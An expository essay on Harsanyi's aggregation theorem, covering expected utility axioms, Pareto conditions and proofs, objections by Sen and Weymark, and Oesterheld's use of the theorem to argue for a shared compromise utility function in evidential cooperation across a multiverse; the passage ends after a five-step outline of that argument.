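# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and weighted-sum compromise utility functions

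## Expected utility, unanimity and cooperation without contact

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem concerns how to combine the preferences of several individuals into a single group ranking. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955 to defend a broadly utilitarian view of social welfare. He assumed that the individuals' preferences and the group's ranking all obey expected utility theory, and that the group's ranking never goes against a preference all the individuals share. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions.

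Some decision theorists have since used the theorem in a way Harsanyi did not have in mind. They think that agents can cooperate even if they live too far apart in the universe to ever meet or exchange a signal. Oesterheld (2017) appealed to Harsanyi's theorem in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* to argue that all such agents should maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, a *compromise utility function*. Following the argument requires some utility theory and an account of how agents could cooperate without contact.

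### Utility and its units

A lottery, in the decision theorist's sense, is an option that yields various outcomes with given probabilities. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries amount to maximizing expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

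- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a chance of B, with C otherwise, at least as much as the same chance of A, with C otherwise.

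Each of these axioms has critics, and the best-known objection is to independence. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options pay $2,400 in 66 cases out of 100. If they instead pay nothing in those cases, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. Independence forbids this switch because only the part common to both options has changed. The economist Maurice Allais devised the problem in the 1950s, and people still disagree about whether the axiom is wrong or the people who switch are making a mistake.

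If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, lotteries can be used to measure her utilities. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) concerns a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and represents the same preferences. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. This change is called a positive affine transformation. It is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes both the zero point and the size of a degree.

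The choice of scale is harmless for one person, but it matters when we add up the utilities of two. Suppose two travellers share the preferences just described, and one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok are available. On the 0-to-1 scale, the utilities add up to 1.75 whoever gets Cardiff. If we move only the first traveller to the 1-to-5 scale, the total is 5.75 if the first goes to Cardiff and 5 if the second does. Maximising the total now means giving Cardiff to the first, although nobody's preferences have changed. We can't tell from the preferences which scale is right, because one traveller may be thrilled by Cardiff and the other may find it only the least bad option, yet both would rank every lottery identically. Anyone who adds up utilities therefore has to choose the units on some other basis, and, as Oesterheld points out, this is the same task as choosing the weights.

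### What an agreement can achieve

Some outcomes are better for everyone than others, whatever units we use to measure utility. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who live in different places and care about what happens in both. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Alice gains one unit of utility for every unit of resource spent on her goals in either place. Bob gains √(2*x*) units of utility from *x* units spent on his goals in one place, so his returns diminish separately in each place.

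If both look after themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. This is wasteful because the last unit Bob spends on himself does little for him, whereas Alice's first unit would do a great deal.

| Alice spends on Bob's goals | Bob spends on Bob's goals | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |

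The top row is the *disagreement point*, the utilities the parties get if there is no compromise. (The table simplifies here, because it is hard to define "no compromise" among parties who never negotiated.) The other rows lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of achievable combinations of utilities at which nobody can gain without somebody losing. In all of these rows, Alice and Bob spend equal amounts on Bob's goals. If one of them spent more, shifting some of that spending to the other place would help Bob without hurting Alice.

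Alice and Bob both prefer the row with utilities 11 and 4 to the disagreement point, so a compromise that ranked the disagreement point higher would violate Harsanyi's unanimity condition. Unanimity doesn't determine how to choose between 11 and 4 and another point on the frontier, such as 10.5 and 4.24, because Alice prefers the first and Bob prefers the second.

### The donation game

Alice and Bob could sign a contract if they could talk. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter posed a problem for people who can't communicate. In Oesterheld's simplified version, Hofstadter sends the same letter to 20 people, and each must reply "C" or "D" without consulting the others. Replying C (for cooperate) adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while replying D (for defect) adds $5 to the player's own. The players care only about their own money, and Hofstadter tells them in the letter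 that they think alike about such strange problems.

If all 20 players cooperate, each receives 19 × $2 = $38. A lone defector among cooperators receives $43, and a lone cooperator among defectors receives nothing. Whatever the other 19 do, a player gets $5 more by defecting (sending D). Standard game theorists therefore recommend D, but if all 20 players follow that advice, each receives $5.

Now suppose the other players are exact copies of you, reading the same letter in the same surroundings. Your choice doesn't affect theirs, and D still pays $5 more against any fixed set of replies. But the copies reason as you do and will reach the same choice, so everyone gets $38 if you choose C and $5 if you choose D. A small difference, such as a lost childhood memory or a letter in another typeface, will very probably not change a copy's answer. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds *superrationality*,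 with "super" used as in "superorganism".

Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how probable each outcome is given that one performs it. Let *p* be the probability that any given other player cooperates if you do, and *q* the probability that she cooperates if you defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 38*p* dollars and defecting one of 5 + 38*q* dollars, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* − *q* is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13. The difference is 1 between exact copies, so players who are much less alike can still meet this condition.

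Causal decision theorists can accept all these probabilities and still send D, because they judge an act by what it causes, and your sending C doesn't cause anyone else to send C. *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers the same dispute in a two-player version with "psychological twins" and calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of good things but does nothing to produce them. The classic test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. People who take one box tend to leave rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the situation rewards irrationality, and that even a rich one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can concede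 that it would have been wise to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction, while maintaining that two-boxing is rational once the prediction has been made.

That concession would cover some donation games too. Someone who learns today that she will play against copies of herself made tonight can commit now to cooperating, which causes all the copies to cooperate. But the concession gives her no reason to cooperate with strangers who already exist beyond her reach. The case for cooperation at a distance therefore depends on giving at least some credence to a non-causal decision theory, which is a minority view. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 20% favoured taking one, and specialists in decision theory leaned further towards two.

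### Partners in a large universe

Even for those who accept it, superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth, because they know too much about one another. In a variant by Oesterheld, a postal worker who has predicted replies almost flawlessly in the past tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so *p* and *q* are nearly equal and she does better to defect.

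Nobody has information of that kind about civilizations beyond the observable universe, and there may be a great many such civilizations. Space may be infinite, which the physicist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular cosmological model. The theory of eternal inflation implies many universes with differing physical constants. In informal polls that Oesterheld mentions, between 10% and 50% of physicists accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which reality constantly branches. If any one of these theories is true, there are probably agents elsewhere who reason about decisions very much as some humans do.

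These agents can trade only if some of them want different things. They could, the argument goes, because how people reason and what they care about can vary independently. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, two agents deciding whether to press a button face the same problem even if one stands to win apples and the other money, as long as each wants the prize equally. (MSR, short for "multiverse-wide superrationality", is the older name for what most writers now call *evidential cooperation in large worlds*: cooperation with similar agents one cannot interact with, because one's own choice is evidence about theirs.) The agents must also care about what happens far away, since someone who wants only her own comfort has nothing to gain from a kindness in another galaxy.

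Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can advance her own cause by 1 unit or, with the same effort, advance the causes of distant agents who value art, science and happy societies by 100. Elsewhere, an agent devoted to art lives in a world full of interesting things but also of misery, which she could easily relieve. Both would gain if each worked toward the other's goals.

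He also works through a perfectly symmetric case, in which *n* agents make perfectly correlated decisions. Each can produce *b* units for her own values, or *c* units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the *n*. If all serve themselves, each gets *b*. If all serve others, each has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from any one agent's act, so over *n* acts she can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc*. They should therefore serve others whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents, and it gives an agent's own values no more weight than anyone else's.

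The argument depends mostly on the assumption that decisions are perfectly correlated across agents with different values. The Center on Long-Term Risk post calls the assumption that one's decision is evidence about agents with other goals "far from a trivial assumption", and DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks agents plausibly correlate much more strongly with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, the expected utility calculation changes, because cooperation has a downside that is hidden in the symmetric case. When an agent sets aside her own cause to help strangers, that is evidence that her like-minded counterparts elsewhere are doing the same, so her cause loses their work as well as her own. In Treutlein's model, a compromise benefits her only if the help she can expect from agents with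 other values outweighs that loss.

People often discuss evidential cooperation alongside *acausal trade*, the wider idea that agents without causal contact can reach mutual benefit by reasoning about or simulating one another. In the usual picture of acausal trade, each party has a detailed model of the other, perhaps its source code, and cooperates if and only if it predicts that the other will. This could lead to an endless regress in which each predicts the other's prediction, although researchers have shown that suitably written programs can avoid it. Evidential cooperators instead treat their own decision as evidence of what similar agents will decide, without modelling those agents in detail, which is why advocates think humans could already practise evidential cooperation. Treutlein doubts that this distinction is principled. To know what my cooperating indicates about a similar but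 not identical agent, I have to work out what she would conclude in her own, slightly different situation, while she is trying to work out the same about me. This objection seems right, and it matters more the less alike the agents are.

### When the parties are not alike

Correlated agents share a way of deciding, but they need not all choose the same act. In a game from the LessWrong wiki's entry on *acausal trade*, a player wins a billion dollars if she alone asks for it, and nobody wins if two or more ask. The best rule for 20 similar players is for each to ask with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. This rule is easy to find because all 20 players are in the same position.

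Oesterheld drops that feature in a problem about cake. Three players who make decisions in strongly correlated ways know one another's tastes and which cakes each one has, but cannot communicate. Each sends one box of cake to each of the others before opening any they receive. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. Compared with keeping their own cakes, all three would be better off if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla, player 2 with one strawberry, and player 3 with two vanilla.

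That is only one of infinitely many divisions that improve on keeping everything, and it is not even efficient, because player 1 could then swap her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, which would benefit her at no loss to player 3. There is also no single act called "cooperate" for the players to converge on. If player 1 sends strawberry cake to player 2, it is unclear whether she should expect vanilla in return, and how much. It is also unclear whether player 3 should receive the least because she has the least to offer. Because the players resemble each other, each has reason to think that the others will settle such questions as she does, but this leaves open how parties with different values, resources and opportunities ought to settle them.

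## What Harsanyi's theorem says and why it is true

Harsanyi's theorem limits the principles the players in the cake problem could use to divide their cakes, if they want a single ranking of all the possible results, and of lotteries over those results, to guide everyone's choices. It doesn't settle how they should divide the cakes. Harsanyi had in mind the moral judgements someone makes about society as a whole, but the ranking could also belong to a government, or to parties who have agreed to pursue a common goal. Whoever adopts such a ranking is the *evaluator*.

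### The theorem and its versions

Suppose there are finitely many parties, numbered 1 to *n*, whose preferences among lotteries all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Let *u*₁ be a utility function for party 1, *u*₂ one for party 2, and so on. The evaluator's ranking satisfies the axioms too, so she has a utility function *U*. Harsanyi's remaining assumption connects her ranking to the parties' preferences. In its original form, *Pareto indifference*, it requires her to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the parties are. It follows that there are numbers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b* such that

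*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*.

The constant *b* has no effect on any comparison, so the ranking depends only on the coefficients *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Pareto indifference alone doesn't guarantee that they are positive. An evaluator who wants everyone to have as little utility as possible, with *U* = −(*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ), satisfies it because she is indifferent whenever everybody else is.

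Stronger conditions exclude her. The economist John Weymark studied several of them in 1991. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato summarizes the main results roughly as follows.

| Condition | What it requires, for any lotteries *p* and *q* | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If every party is indifferent between *p* and *q*, so is the evaluator. | *U* is a sum with coefficients of any sign. |
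| Ex ante Pareto | If every party likes *p* at least as much as *q*, so does the evaluator. | *U* is a sum with non-negative weights. |
| Strong Pareto | Ex ante Pareto holds, and if some party also strictly prefers *p*, so does the evaluator. | *U* is a sum with positive weights. |

Weymark calls the middle condition "semistrong Pareto". It is *ex ante* because it covers lotteries before anyone knows how they will turn out. Its counterpart, *ex post Pareto*, covers only final outcomes and is much less demanding.

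The weaker condition *weak Pareto*, which requires the evaluator to prefer one lottery to another whenever every party strictly prefers it, does not guarantee that a weighted sum represents her preferences. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2026) repeats an example of Weymark's with three outcomes. One party cares only that the first outcome happens, and the other cares only that it doesn't. They never both strictly prefer one lottery to another, so the evaluator satisfies weak Pareto whatever she prefers. She might care only that the third outcome happens, and no weighted sum of the parties' utilities represents that preference.

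Weak Pareto is enough if everyone strictly prefers some lottery *r* to another lottery *s*, because it then implies ex ante Pareto. Suppose everyone likes *p* at least as much as *q*. If we mix a small chance of *r* into *p* and the same chance of *s* into *q*, everyone strictly prefers the first mixture, so the evaluator must prefer it too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity she must like *p* at least as much as *q*.

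### Two people and four outcomes

A small example illustrates most of the reasoning. The table below gives Mei's and Ravi's utilities for four possible outcomes. The last column shows the scores of an evaluator who rates each outcome by the utility of whoever is worse off.

| Outcome | Mei's utility | Ravi's utility | Utility of the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
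| *c* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take any evaluator who maximizes expected utility and satisfies Pareto indifference. The zero point of her utility scale is arbitrary, so let *U*(*d*) = 0. Let *U*(*a*) = α and *U*(*b*) = β. So far α and β can be any numbers, but *U*(*c*) is not a third free choice.

The values of α and β determine the evaluator's utility for *c*. A lottery with a 0.4 chance of *a*, a 0.4 chance of *b* and a 0.2 chance of *d* gives Mei an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, and Ravi's is also 0.4. Outcome *c* gives each of them 0.4 for certain. Both are indifferent between *c* and the lottery, so the evaluator must be too, and *U*(*c*) = 0.4α + 0.4β. Her utility for every outcome is therefore α times Mei's utility plus β times Ravi's. Because she maximizes expected utility, the same formula covers every lottery over the four outcomes.

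Neither person prefers *d* to *a*, so ex ante Pareto implies that α can't be negative. Comparing *d* with *b* shows the same for β. If strong Pareto holds, both are positive.

The evaluator who looks only at the worse-off person has to break one of the rules. She scores *c* at 0.4 and both *a* and *b* at 0, so if she maximizes the expected value of her scores, she prefers *c* to a coin flip between *a* and *b*. Mei and Ravi both prefer the flip, since each expects 0.5 from it and only 0.4 from *c*. The conflict arises only when there is risk. She satisfies ex post Pareto, because she never goes against a preference that Mei and Ravi share between two of the four outcomes.

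She may think it is bad that the flip is certain to leave one person with everything and the other with nothing, even if both are willing to take the chance. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality of well-being for its own sake have a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. She could instead score each lottery by the lower of the two expected utilities, and so agree that the flip is better. But she would then be indifferent between *a* and *b* while preferring a flip between them to either, which violates independence.

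Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about dividing fruit between two people to explain why the evaluator's utility is a sum of individual utilities. Mei would like an apple and Ravi a strawberry, and neither much wants a coconut. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of a coconut either way, so both are indifferent between the lotteries, and so is the evaluator. It therefore can't matter to her whether people do well together or separately. If it did, the value of Mei's getting something could depend on what Ravi had, and there would be no reason to expect a sum.

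### The general proof

When there are finitely many outcomes, the general case takes only a little geometry. If we list the outcomes in some order, a utility function is a vector of their utilities, and a lottery is a vector of their probabilities. The expected utility of the lottery is the dot product of the two vectors, which we find by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Switching from one lottery to another changes the probabilities by a vector *v* whose entries sum to zero, since any probability gained by some outcomes comes from others. Conversely, for any *v* whose entries sum to zero, adding a small enough positive multiple of *v* to the lottery that makes all outcomes equally likely keeps every probability from falling below zero, so the result is another lottery. A party with utility vector *u* likes this change if *u*·*v* is positive and dislikes it if *u*·*v*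 is negative.

Let *C* be the set of all vectors *a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b***1**, where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are non-negative, *b* is any number, and **1** is the vector of all 1s. This set is a closed convex cone, which means that it contains its boundary and all sums and positive multiples of its members. The theorem for ex ante Pareto amounts to the claim that *U* is in *C*.

Suppose it is not. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface through the origin then separates *U* from the cone. In other words, there is a vector *v* such that *x*·*v* is at least zero for every *x* in *C*, while *U*·*v* is negative. We can now work out what *v* has to be like:

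1. The cone contains both **1** and −**1**, so **1**·*v* can be neither negative nor positive. The entries of *v* therefore sum to zero, and *v* is a possible change of lottery.
2. The cone contains every party's utility vector, so no party dislikes the change.
3. Since *U*·*v* is negative, the evaluator does dislike it.

This contradicts ex ante Pareto, so *U* must be in *C*. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives essentially this argument, and *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* (Border 1985) had already used a separating hyperplane to prove the version for Pareto indifference.

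Hänni also gives a quicker proof of that version. Let *w* be the part of *U* that is at right angles to **1** and to every party's utility vector. A change of lottery in the direction of *w* leaves all the parties indifferent, so it must leave the evaluator indifferent too, which means *U*·*w* = 0. But *U*·*w* is the squared length of *w*, so *w* is zero. *U* is therefore a linear combination of **1** and the parties' utility vectors, which means, informally, that the evaluator can't care about anything that no party cares about.

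The proof for strong Pareto needs one more step. Suppose we try to subtract a small positive multiple of *u*₁ from *U* without leaving the cone. The cone has finitely many flat faces, so this can fail only if *U* lies on a face that *u*₁ does not lie on. The vector pointing inwards at right angles to that face would then describe a change that party 1 strictly likes, nobody dislikes, and the evaluator is indifferent to. Strong Pareto rules that out, so we can write *U* with a positive weight for party 1 and no negative weights. The same is true for every other party, and averaging these *n* ways of writing *U* gives everyone a positive weight.

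Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, found a short proof for Pareto indifference that also works with infinitely many outcomes. For each lottery, write down the list of expected utilities it gives to the parties. Pareto indifference implies that two lotteries with the same list have the same value to the evaluator, so *U* is a function of the list alone. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each party's expected utility is halfway between its two original values, and so is the evaluator's. The same is true of mixtures in any other proportion. A function that always respects mixtures in this way has to be linear, apart from a constant. (There must still be finitely many parties, since the list has to be finite.)

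Harsanyi's own proof had a gap. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk recount, he tacitly assumed that any outcome for one person could occur together with any outcome for another. Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. By then it was unnecessary, because Fishburn, in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*, and Border had proved the theorem without it. Peter Hammond later published a simpler proof, which inspired Hänni's.

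Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard the assumption as harmless in ethics, where we can consider any logically possible situation, but it causes problems when the parties have opinions about the same things. If one party wants as much art as possible to exist and another wants as little as possible, we can't imagine an outcome that gives both their favourite result. A compromise between value systems therefore relies on the repaired theorem.

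### Evaluators who nearly respect unanimity

Nascimento shows that one small departure from unanimity can't make *U* look nothing like a weighted sum. The theorem would otherwise be of little practical use, because actual evaluators might depart from unanimity now and then, out of carelessness or because they put a little value on equality.

He relaxes ex ante Pareto by an amount ε. If every party likes *x* at least as much as *y*, the evaluator may still prefer *y*, as long as *U*(*y*) exceeds *U*(*x*) by at most ε. This condition holds exactly when some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with non-negative weights and an added constant, is within ε/2 of *U* for every lottery. A similar result holds for Pareto indifference, with weights of any sign.

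An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose an evaluator values *a* and *b* at 0.5 each and *d* at 0. Averaging Mei's and Ravi's utilities would give *c* a value of 0.4, but she adds 0.04 because *c* gives them equal utility, so she values it at 0.44. Mei and Ravi are indifferent between *c* and the lottery that gives *a*, *b* and *d* with chances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which she values at 0.40. This is her largest violation, so ε is 0.04. The average of the two utilities matches her values for *a*, *b* and *d* but is 0.04 too low for *c*. If we add 0.02 to it everywhere, it is 0.02 too high for *a*, *b* and *d* and 0.02 too low for *c*, so it is never off by more than ε/2. No other weighted sum has a smaller maximum error. Nascimento proves that, under mild technical conditions, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is always exactly half of the largest violation.

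The evaluator who looks only at the worse-off person does much worse by this measure. She values *c* at 0.4 and a lottery that Mei and Ravi like just as much at 0, so her largest violation is 0.4, which is also the full range of her scores. The weighted sum nearest to her is the constant 0.2, which gives neither person any weight. The result is informative only when ε is small compared with the range of *U*.

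The size of ε also depends on the unit we use for the evaluator's utility. Multiplying *U* by 1,000 multiplies ε by 1,000 without changing her preferences, so a violation is small only relative to some other difference she cares about. Rescaling the parties' utilities doesn't change the bound. Positive weights are harder to guarantee. In one of Nascimento's examples, an approximate version of strong Pareto holds but no sum with positive weights is close enough, so he introduces a more complicated condition that guarantees one.

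If such an evaluator chooses what is best by her own *U* rather than by the nearby weighted sum, she may undervalue the better option by up to ε/2 and overvalue the one she picks by up to ε/2. Her choice is therefore at most ε worse than the best one available, as measured by the weighted sum. This offers some reassurance about compromises that people carry out imperfectly. But the result allows only for lapses in unanimity, and still assumes that the evaluator and all the parties always maximize expected utility.

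### What remains open about the weights

Every choice of non-negative weights yields an evaluator who satisfies ex ante Pareto. For instance, an evaluator who adopts party 1's utility function and ignores everyone else satisfies it, because any unanimous preference is also party 1's preference. Strong Pareto rules this out when the others care about something party 1 is indifferent to, but giving each of them a weight of one in a billion would satisfy it.

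We also can't always tell from the evaluator's ranking what the weights are. With Mei and Ravi we can, once we choose a unit for *U*, because only Mei has a preference between *a* and *d*, and only Ravi has one between *b* and *d*. In general, the weights are unique up to a common factor if and only if, for each party, there are two lotteries between which only that party has a preference. Coulhon and Mongin prove that this condition holds exactly when no party's utility function is a linear combination of the others' plus a constant.

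Parties with overlapping values easily violate this condition. In an example adapted from Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, the third of three parties has the utility function *u*₃ = *u*₁ + *u*₂, and the evaluator maximizes *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃. We can describe the same evaluator in any of these ways:

- She maximizes 2*u*₁ + 2*u*₂ and gives party 3 no weight.
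- She maximizes 2*u*₃ and gives the other two no weight.
- She maximizes 3*u*₁ + 3*u*₂ − *u*₃, with a negative weight for party 3.

All three descriptions lead to identical choices, so party 3 has no single true weight. Coulhon and Mongin thought that in some such cases every possible set of weights would include a zero or negative weight, even under strong Pareto. The averaging argument shows that this was a mistake, and Fleurbaey and Mongin state the corrected result.

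With *k* outcomes, the weights of *k* or more parties are never unique, because the utility vectors lie in a *k*-dimensional space and the constant vector **1** takes up one dimension. We could choose a largest possible set of parties with independent utility functions and set the other weights to zero, but there will usually be several such sets and no good reason to prefer one. This ambiguity doesn't matter for deciding what to do, but it makes it harder to judge whether a compromise is fair by looking at its weights.

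The theorem is also limited to one fixed list of utility functions. If party 1's preferences changed, it would allow the evaluator to change all her weights. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilitarians want to weigh everyone's interests in the same way whatever those interests turn out to be. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, replied with a version in which the evaluator has a rule for ranking lotteries under every possible list of utility functions. How the rule ranks two lotteries can depend only on the utilities they give the parties. The same weights then apply to every list, and they are equal if it also makes no difference which party has which utility function.

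Mongin's rule again depends on the choice of units, because doubling party 1's utility function would double party 1's influence. It is appropriate only if the units already reflect how the parties compare.

Karni and Weymark (2023) obtain equal weights from a single list by adding an axiom of impartiality. It says that if two parties have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the evaluator must be indifferent too. The result is *relative utilitarianism*, which scales each party's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them. But whether two preferences are "equally strong" depends on the scale, so an evaluator who doubts that all parties care equally about getting their best outcome will not find the axiom compelling.

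### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought his theorem was an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and Weymark objected that the theorem isn't about total well-being. It is about weighted sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and nobody has shown that these utilities measure how well off people are.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with people whose utility is the square root of their well-being. Such people are cautious, so they prefer 5 units of well-being for certain (utility 2.24) to an even chance of 10 or nothing (expected utility 1.58). An evaluator who adds their utilities prefers a world where two people have 5 units each (total utility 4.47) to one where one person has 10 and the other has none (3.16), even though total well-being is the same in both. She satisfies all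 of Harsanyi's assumptions, but she is a prioritarian rather than a utilitarian, because she thinks that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are.

On their account, the theorem does establish a connection between risk and inequality. If it is right for a person to be neutral about risks to her own well-being, the evaluator should be neutral about how well-being is distributed, and if it is right for her to be cautious, the evaluator should favour the worse off. A utilitarian can therefore complete Harsanyi's argument by defending neutrality about risk. This isn't easy, because neutrality implies that a decent life is no better for someone than a coin flip between a life with twice as much well-being and one with none.

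Weymark's version of the objection is more radical. Utilities don't have to be on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, since any strictly increasing function of *u*₁ represents party 1's preferences just as accurately. If we replace everyone's expected utility, including the evaluator's, with its exponential, an evaluator who used to maximize the sum of the parties' utilities now maximizes their product. Her preferences haven't changed, so it is hard to see how it could be a deep truth about morality that she adds utilities.

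Harsanyi was unmoved and, in a passage that Greaves quotes, accused Sen of an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" that would have us choose social policies just as utilitarians do while refusing to call the numbers welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was entitled to miss it. In her view, when the early utilitarians spoke of amounts of well-being, they had no definite quantity in mind. Similarly, we can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which one fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to length, surface area or volume until somebody chooses. Harsanyi chose a way to measure well-being and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that measure.

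A critic could reply that well-being can be measured in other ways. We could ask how many years in one condition are as good for someone as one year in another, or count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several such methods, each with questionable assumptions. The time method, for instance, assumes that a life's value is the sum of the values of its years. If one of these methods captured what well-being really is, Sen's question would have a substantive answer, which might not be the one Harsanyi wanted.

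Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's demand for an independent measure and try to meet it. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. She may use any scale that assigns a person more well-being in outcomes that person prefers. They then assume that she can extend her ranking to lotteries while obeying expected utility theory and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, her extended ranking is represented by a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. So the sum of well-being and the weighted sum of utilities must rank the riskless outcomes in the same order. If people's situations can vary independently enough, this is possible only when each person's well-being is itself a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

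All of this assumes that she can extend her ranking. In the square-root example she can't, because the sum of the square roots and the sum of well-being order the outcomes differently. A utilitarian who thinks people are right to be cautious about their own well-being must therefore give up either expected utility theory or Pareto indifference. This is awkward for a utilitarian, and to that extent Fleurbaey and Mongin have answered Sen. A prioritarian doesn't face this difficulty, and their argument gives her no reason to change her mind.

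Even if utility measures each person's well-being, we still need a way to compare one person's units with another's. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. One response is that the evaluator's choices reveal the comparisons she makes, an idea Karni and Weymark (2024) trace to Ken Binmore and to Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo. This tells us how to interpret her weights once she has them, but it doesn't help her choose them.

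Much of this debate doesn't matter if the aim is trade. What happens in a distant galaxy may not affect the well-being of an agent devoted to art, but she still has preferences about it and will want a compromise that satisfies them better. Her utility function only needs to represent those preferences correctly. Weymark's point about sums and products doesn't matter here either, because the two descriptions recommend the same acts. Hänni lists intelligent alien species agreeing to pursue common goals among the theorem's possible applications, and treats the Pareto condition as a test of a joint policy. If a policy might choose *q* over *p* even though everyone likes *p* at least as much and someone likes it more, then another policy is no worse for anyone and better for someone. Traders have reason to care about this whether or not they are utilitarians.

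The difficulty about units does carry over to trade, in a different form. A moral evaluator who thinks suffering matters more than art could give extra weight to the agent who wants to reduce suffering. The agent devoted to art does not share that judgement, so she has no reason to accept a worse deal because of it.

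## From the theorem to one objective shared across a multiverse

Traders who can't negotiate have to work out the terms of their trade separately. Oesterheld wants each of them to adopt the same compromise utility function, with impartial weights, and then do their part to maximize it. Harsanyi's theorem supports only part of this proposal, because it is about one evaluator with one ranking. Across a multiverse, every party is an evaluator, and the theorem would allow each of them to pick different weights.

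### The argument step by step

Oesterheld's reasoning has roughly five steps:

1. In asymmetric problems, an agent can't calculate how much utility to expect given each of her possible acts.
2. She should therefore choose by a substitute criterion. She adopts a compromise utility function *U*, finds the joint plan for all parties that maximizes its expected value, and carries out her part of that plan.
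3. *U* should obey expected utility theory and satisfy ex ante Pareto.
4. By Harsanyi's theorem, *U* is then a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, with non-negative weights.
5. The other parties reason as she does and adopt the same *U*, so everybody gains.

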